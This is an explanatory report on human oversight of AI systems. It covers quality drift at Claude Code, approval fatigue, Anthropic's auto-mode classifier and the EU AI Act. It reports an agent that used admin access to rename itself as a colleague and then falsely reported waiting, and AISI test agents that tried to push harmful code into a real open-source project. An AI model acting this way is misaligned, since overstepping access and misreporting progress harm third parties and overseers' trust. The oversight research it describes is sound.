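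On 12 April 2026, the operator of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. By his figures, the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The dates also count against the claim, because by 12 April Anthropic had restored the default effort and fixed the deletion of reasoning, and it had not yet introduced the length limit.

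Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, made a more careful case by analysing 6,852 Claude Code sessions. In these logs, Claude's estimated depth of reasoning fell sharply from February. Claude also stopped early more often and began to edit code before studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News (as bcherny) that a February update had only hidden the reasoning from the screen. If so, an estimate based on visible reasoning could fall with no change in the model. The early stopping and hasty edits are better evidence, because anyone can observe them directly. Cherny conceded that two changes to how much Claude reasons had probably affected what users saw. The April review does not discuss one of these changes, which dates from 9 February.

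OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug that made replies switch language had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also changed how they worked. They connected more outside tools, and more of them had conversations so long that Codex had to replace the history with a summary, which lowers accuracy each time. This change in use is data shift, and it means that users can be right that their results have got worse even if the provider has changed nothing.

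The OpenAI team learned more from complaints by linking each report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. It also moved all employees to the public setup, six months before Anthropic promised to do so for a larger share of its own staff. Yet according to the user who found it, the investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traces the fault to a security change that OpenAI had released on 1 October, a month before it published its findings. The user reported the fault on 8 January 2026 with its cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. The code for Codex's command-line program is public, so an outsider could diagnose the fault as well as report it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have diagnosed the faults on Claude's servers.

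### Measuring quality from outside

Independent trackers measure Claude Code's performance daily instead of relying on impressions. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one that runs the latest Claude Code on a selection of programming tasks. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports results from the same benchmark. Claude Code solved about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to 52% in the last week or so of tracking. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% across three versions.

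Brown sells a service for switching between models, which gives him an interest in finding drift. The late drop may still be real, but daily results are very noisy. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the true rate is 65%, chance will often move the result by several points, and the 95% range is 13 points either way. A test at the 5% level will flag about five days in 95 even if nothing has changed. Brown sensibly advises readers to ignore a single bad day and look for a bad week. Over a week, the range shrinks to about five points either way.

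Such a tracker would probably have missed two of the three changes of 2026. Detecting a fall from 65% to 62% takes about 1,600 tasks, or a month at 50 a day, but the length limit lasted only four days. If the tracker runs every task without a break, it would never trigger the deletion of reasoning.

Other researchers look for changes in a model's behaviour without judging whether it has become better or worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API connections every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned, which shift if someone alters the model or the way it runs. The paper found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So users who suspect an unannounced change are sometimes right, though the change may be harmless or an improvement.

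Many companies do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore proposes a method that needs only the model's replies and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. It searches for "border inputs", prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give different answers, so that a tiny change to the model visibly changes how often it gives each one. The method would have shown nothing in spring 2026, when the API was unaffected. In early August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

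Programmers' ratings cover the whole product, including sessions that someone leaves and resumes. *Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) describes Benenson's tool Code Canary, which asks programmers to rate the code after a session and say how many corrections they had to make. It pools the answers by AI tool, type of task and programming language. The ratings include sessions that went well, so a fall in the average is stronger evidence of a decline than a burst of angry posts. Ratings still depend on who takes part and what they have been reading about the model. The number of corrections depends less on mood. If the tool also recorded the software version and any long pause in the session, engineers could check whether a decline began with a particular release.

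## AI agents: approving actions and reviewing work

Claude Code, whose faults programmers noticed in 2026, is an agent. It works through many steps on its own, reading files, writing code and running commands until it finishes or stops to ask a question. An agent's overseer has to judge a long series of actions, some of which take effect immediately, whereas a radiologist checking an AI's suggestion has one output to judge. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that giving an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal.

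*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed badly at a task in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. During the 22-minute run, it copied nothing and never changed the account name back.

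### Three ways to oversee an agent

An overseer can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Only approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. It would have worked in the case of the renamed account if the request had clearly described what the agent was about to do. But approval is a poor way to notice a bad plan made up of harmless steps, and it doesn't help when an agent is waiting for a reply that will never come, because there is no action to refuse.

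Someone watching the chat would soon have seen that the agent was stuck, but by then the account already had its new name. Watching works for problems that develop slowly, such as a loop or a wrong approach, but it cannot stop a command that deletes a database in one second.

Someone who reviewed the work at the end would have found no server running, but might never have learned about the renamed account, which was not part of the work the agent was supposed to deliver. Reviewing at the end is often the check that takes the least effort, and it can work well for code because the reviewer can run the program.

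Late review also finds mistakes after the agent has built on them. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run and took a median of 67% of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So in about 60 of the 95 runs, a person who read the log before the failure could have found evidence that no agent had acted on.

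That is encouraging for human reviewers, but an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures. If successful runs contain just as many contradictions, a reviewer who followed up every one would waste a lot of time.

### What people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

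Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests concern routine commands, and if 97 in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two figures do not measure the same kind of attention.

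A better test uses a request with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

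The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with files they cared about, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. People who click quickly see more requests, so they may account for part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a feature that replaces manual approval. Still, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so manual approval is unlikely to be a reliable safeguard despite these limitations in the evidence.

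Many real users have turned off at least some permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users can still review the finished code, but they can't block those actions in advance.

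### From approving to interrupting

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions become more common as well, from 5% of turns for new users to around 9% for experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

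Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. A user who decides on each action before it runs can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The interruption rate is also weak evidence about safety. In Anthropic's sample, which Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed.

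Agents get harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That exceeds the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited.

People may need to watch an agent less closely if it stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Asking helps when the model recognises that it is uncertain. The agent in the chat example believed it had already asked Alex Turner, so it had no reason to check with anyone.

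### Limits on deployed agents

Organisations can also make oversight easier by giving an agent less to do between checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

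Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74% used human evaluation and 52% had a language model judge the output (they could name several methods). Pan and colleagues conclude that deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. This fits what they heard in interviews, that experts often approved an agent's suggestions before anyone acted on them. With so few answers, though, the true share using human evaluation could easily be 60% or 90%, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks.

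Some teams limited the harm an agent's mistakes could cause. One agent that investigated software failures could write a report for an engineer but could not change the live system. Other teams had a language model rate its confidence in each output, then sent experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is needed to show how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high.

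The data come from April to November 2025, and agents can now work for much longer, so the step counts are probably out of date. The teams' reasons for using human reviewers are less dated. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but most other work has no quick automatic check. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may become apparent only when the company loses money or a patient waits too long for approval. Finance was one of the most common fields in the survey, and US banks have to work out much of how to oversee agents themselves, because regulators left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models.

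### Why accuracy does not predict reviewing effort

Sending only an agent's low-confidence cases to an expert saves time if those cases include most of the agent's errors. Suppose two agents each get 75 of 100 cases right, and each reports low confidence in 30. The first agent's 30 cases include 20 of its 25 errors, so an expert who corrects those leaves five. The second agent's confidence predicts errors no better than chance, so its 30 cases contain only seven or eight errors on average. To leave five errors, the expert would have to review about 80 of the second agent's cases, nearly three times as many.

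Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The evaluation accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as going to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

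R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right.

Chatrath and colleagues chose the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. A system qualified if R was at least 76% with 95% confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. GPT-5.4 qualified with 39.2% of cases going to review, and Sonnet 5 with 29.6%.

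The published totals imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases that skipped review, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. With h at 0.9, the formula gives

- Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86
- GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.78 + 0.392 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83

Sonnet 5 needed less review and still reached slightly higher reliability because its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the sepsis model, was 0.68 for Sonnet 5's confidence and 0.60 for GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUC, so a buyer cannot tell from accuracy alone how many reviewers to hire.

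The exact gap between the two systems is less reliable. Some models output only a few different confidence values, so there are few possible thresholds, and the nearest one may send far more cases to review than the target requires. Although Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative, 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

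The reviewers' accuracy, h, is a larger uncertainty. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the value of 0.9 is an assumption. If reviewers got only 70% right, R would be about 80% for Sonnet 5 and 75% for GPT-5.4, which would then miss the target. A value below 0.9 is quite possible, since cases where an agent has low confidence may also be hard for people, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer may just accept it. A deployer would have to measure h with its own staff.

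### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect h to fall over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each action, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can properly review them.

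*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, documents the rules of thumb they use to get around such difficulties. Mitchell and colleagues give two examples from research on experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These rules save time, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests are too narrow.

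Mitchell and colleagues expect users to lose skill over time, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading it properly, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users check those even less. Training on user approval similarly encouraged flattery in ChatGPT.

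The decline among Anthropic's testers fits fatigue within a single session, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence of lasting deskilling. Some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite are about people who used AI to write essays, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but they have not tested it.

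Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's data partly support both views. Experienced users adapted by interrupting more, but they also let more actions through without looking at them.

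The paper proposes remedies for developers and for employers. The table gives an example of each, with evidence for it from other cases.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's | Did not help physicians who judged heart sounds |
| Fewer decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the user reviews all the changes together | Users reject plans more often than single actions, though not always for safety |
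| Measuring attention | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the overseer finds | Exposed poor attention in Anthropic's study |
| Practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI | No direct test among endoscopists |
| Workload | Breaks and rotation between tasks | Fits the decline within testers' sessions |
| Roles | The overseer gains nothing from approving | Banks have long used independent validators, with few published results |

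Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike a product that keeps making them think. Separating roles is hard for a programmer who works alone with an agent, because the same person approves the action and wants the task finished.

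### Letting software check first

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks where human judgement isn't needed. Anthropic has gone further with auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a model called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

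Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the testers disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

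The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. People who click through every request are therefore a poor backup for the classifier. They might do better with only a handful of requests a day, but the study did not test that. Fewer requests alone are unlikely to be enough, because the testers approved many dangerous commands even early in a session.

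A classifier can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking too much. One that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic's announcement does not include a false alarm rate for this study. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, which suggests that the classifier does not constantly interrupt work.

Data from real use point the same way as the study. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

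Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems a sensible use of limited attention. A developer with ten minutes for 100 requests can spend six seconds on each. If the classifier handles 95 of them, the developer can spend two minutes on each of the other five. But as the classifier improves, users will see fewer dangerous commands and have less practice at spotting the ones that get through. Planted errors would show whether users can still recognise a dangerous command.

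### A harmful contribution that people stopped

Human review can work under the right conditions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards were deliberately switched off. In ten of these runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, where outsiders can read the code and propose changes.

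The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about the code. AISI also describes a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

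These people had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They were examining a proposed contribution rather than clicking through requests in the middle of their own task, and they knew enough about code to recognise the danger. The project would not include the change unless the maintainer accepted it, so doing nothing was safe. They also had no stake in the agent finishing its work. One success cannot show how often maintainers catch harmful code, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

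The agents' own overseers were slower to notice. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. They had the authority and the means to intervene but no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked, which AISI is now adding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening, and argues that tracking what agents do in use is increasingly important.

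## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to have competent overseers

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Most organisations in the earlier cases could decide for themselves how closely to watch their AI, and even the guidance for US banks is not binding. The Act also sets out what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than any other general law. The duty will begin in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others.

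Stand-alone systems are high-risk if organisations use them in certain sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, but generally only if they have a safety function. Software that stops the lift doors from closing on someone has such a function, unlike software that only shortens the wait.

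Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends more on the system's purpose than on its technology. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Both could run on the same language model, but the ranking system is far more likely to be high-risk.

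### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

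The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the part of the Act most relevant to drift and quality loss, but it works only if the overseer knows what performance to expect. A recruiter who hasn't been told that a hiring tool normally recommends three applicants in ten will not find it strange when the tool recommends one in ten.

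The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. A score of 70 from a hiring tool could mean that the applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well, or that the applicant ranks above 70% of the others. If all the applicants are weak, someone who scores 70 on the second scale may be unsuitable. A recruiter who confuses the two scales will make mistakes even if the tool works perfectly.

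Finally, the overseer must be able to ignore, override or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A hiring tool can safely stop at any moment because applications can wait, but a lift should not stop between floors with its doors open.

Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are probably among the main users of the technology, so the exemption could be large.

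How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But some false matches are lookalikes that would fool most people. If each person confirms half of the lookalikes and a tenth of the other false matches, and the two kinds are equally common, each still confirms 30% overall. Both will now confirm

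0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 13%

If the second person signs whatever the first signed, the figure stays at 30%. This is presumably why the article requires separate verification.

### What deployers and providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duty to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this duty in place. The Act's criteria resemble the four requirements that Faas and colleagues adopted for their workshops, but leave out motivation. A company could therefore appoint a skilled recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly and still comply. The 2011 guidance for US banks did address such conflicts of interest.

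Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must report any problems they find, with stricter duties for more serious problems.

| What the deployer has | Whom it must tell | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information about how the system performs | The provider | No fixed time |
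| Reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay, and the deployer must suspend use |
| A serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |

(A market surveillance authority is a national regulator that checks whether products on the market comply with the law.)

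Under *Article 72* of the AI Act, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. According to *Recital 155*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, this monitoring matters for systems that continue to learn after release. It also seems useful for systems that do not change, such as the first Epic Sepsis Model.

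A bank in the EU meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

### A hiring tool whose applicants change

Suppose a logistics company buys a tool that scores applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The provider built it on the records of people in their twenties and thirties who had changed jobs every few years. Then a nearby car factory closes, and the share of applicants who are former factory workers rises from 10% to 40%. Most of these workers are over 50 and have only one employer on their CV.

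The tool recommends 12% of the former factory workers for interview and 30% of everyone else. The share of all applicants it recommends therefore changes as follows:

- before the closure: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 12% ≈ 28%
- after the closure: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 23%

With 200 applicants a month, chance alone typically moves this share by about three percentage points, so a manager who looks only at the total could easily dismiss the fall. If the provider instructs the company to watch only the total, the company could follow the instructions exactly and still miss the problem.

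The gap between the groups doesn't prove that the tool is wrong, because the factory workers might be less suitable. The recruiter who oversees the tool reads 40 of the factory workers' rejected applications and finds 12 people worth interviewing. Several of them had each run a shift of 30 people for ten years. The tool gives this experience no weight, perhaps because hardly anyone in the provider's records had it.

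| Who | What they are placed to notice | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter, as overseer | Good applicants among those the tool rejected | Override those results and report the pattern inside the company |
| The company, as deployer | A change in who applies, and a low rate for one group | Tell the provider. If the tool may be discriminating by age, stop using it and tell the authority as well |
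| The provider | The same pattern at other customers | Find the cause, then correct the tool or its instructions |

The recruiter's report is the step most likely to fail, because none of the three articles names anyone inside the company who must receive it. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Unlike the nurses at Michigan, the recruiter may have nobody to tell. They might just correct the results one at a time, and the provider would never hear about the errors.

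Like a bank, the company never learns how the people it rejected would have done. It could interview a small random sample of applicants with low scores to find out what the tool misses. To learn whether high scores predict good work, it would have to compare them with later appraisals. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a new supervisor's first yearly appraisal comes after that. A company that deletes the logs at the minimum may lose the scores just before it can check them. (Article 26 does require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and data protection law can limit how long a company keeps personal data.)

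### Later dates, a softer training duty and unfinished standards

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether the supporting measures were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text has fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties may start before the standards are ready.

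The most important documents still missing are harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows them can show compliance without proving separately that it meets each requirement. The regulation lists their late preparation as one reason for the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), Raposo writes that the two bodies are still working on the standards and that providers may still be waiting for them when the new deadline arrives.

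Raposo also doubts that one standard can serve fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education. This seems a particular problem for oversight. A standard can specify a stop button for almost any system, but a radiologist and a recruiter need very different information to recognise a mistake.

The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it before their duties begin.

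The regulation also changed the Act's rule on AI literacy, the skills people need to make informed decisions about using AI. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden especially on smaller ones. An employer can probably comply by offering a reasonable course, without showing that anyone learned enough from it.

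AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected to an earlier draft that would have made AI literacy only a recommendation, warning that human oversight would be considerably harder if staff lacked the competence to deal with AI. The final text keeps a duty on employers, and Article 26 separately requires competence and training for anyone who oversees a high-risk system. The change therefore matters more for people who rely on the output without overseeing the system, such as a warehouse manager who sees only the tool's shortlist.

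### The power to intervene and the ability to know when

It is much harder for an inspector to check whether an overseer would know when to stop a system than to check that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has permission to press it. According to a 2025 Verfassungsblog article, oversight may become an "empty shell" when people monitor systems they don't fully understand or control. The heart-sound experiment, in which most participants did not report the AI's decline, supports this concern.

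*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that ordinary compliance testing struggles here because whether overseers understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias depends on the people as well as the product. IAPP reports that companies often assume an organisation chart is enough. A chart shows who has authority, but not whether that person has the competence, training and support that Article 26 also requires. Competence can also decline without practice, a possibility the colonoscopy studies set out to test, and Article 26 sets no date for rechecking it.

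The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes requiring tests of whether oversight works. It cites successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, but also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The logistics company could test its recruiter's oversight by planting some wrongly scored applications in the recruiter's work.

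### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. The study is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither detail.

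In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

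Without AI, the participants favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the conference paper reports that the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The longer report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is less clear, describing only a smaller bias against men in one passage and a reversal among male participants in another. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove German participants' preference for Germans.

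So the professionals did not cancel out the generic AI's bias, although they rejected much of its advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, as they would have by following the AI on one choice in ten and tossing a coin for the rest. A high override rate therefore does not prove good oversight. These overrides did not single out the discriminatory advice, and they cost the participants money. Recruiters using the generic AI chose applicants who had completed 59.9 sums on average, compared with 64.8 if they had always followed it.

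The main finding is that people were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, but they mostly ignored the advice, which left little room for a difference. Their fairness ratings are more informative. Participants with the generic AI rated it about as fair as the others rated the fair AI, despite the warning. This suggests that a provider does little to make overseers more aware by putting a notice on the screen.

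The experiment was also harder than real oversight should be. The researchers asked participants to pick strong performers, not to correct discrimination, and the generic AI predicted performance better, so following it paid more. Participants also didn't learn how their choices turned out. An overseer with a clear duty to prevent discrimination might do better. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

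The Joint Research Centre recommends such guidance in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). It also recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data about their own possible biases. Articles 14 and 26 focus on the AI system and don't expressly require an employer to check the overseer's decisions. At the logistics company, the recruiter could still reject older applicants even if the tool were fair.

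### Can oversight rules make things worse?

An oversight rule that doesn't work may do more harm than no rule. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can legitimise flawed systems. Washington State, for instance, allows government agencies to use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. If reviewers catch few errors, agencies can use facial recognition without the protection that was meant to justify it.

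Green also argues that such rules let vendors and agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's harm onto front-line staff. The recruiter's name may be on every rejection, even on days with 80 applications to review. On paper, the AI Act guards against this fairly well, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the overseer. But an employer could still discipline the recruiter, and a log of the recruiter's approvals would make that easier.

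Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not depend on the overseer alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Providers must also examine their data for bias, and the logs and the provider's monitoring may reveal what an overseer misses. Green defines human oversight as only a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so the criticism does not apply to a committee that reviews results every month.

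This is a good reply to the criticism that the Act relies on one person's vigilance, but a weaker one to the criticism about false security, because the protections depend on each other. A provider's monitoring relies partly on information from deployers, who rely partly on their overseers. If the recruiter misses a problem, the provider may not learn of it unless it collects its own data.

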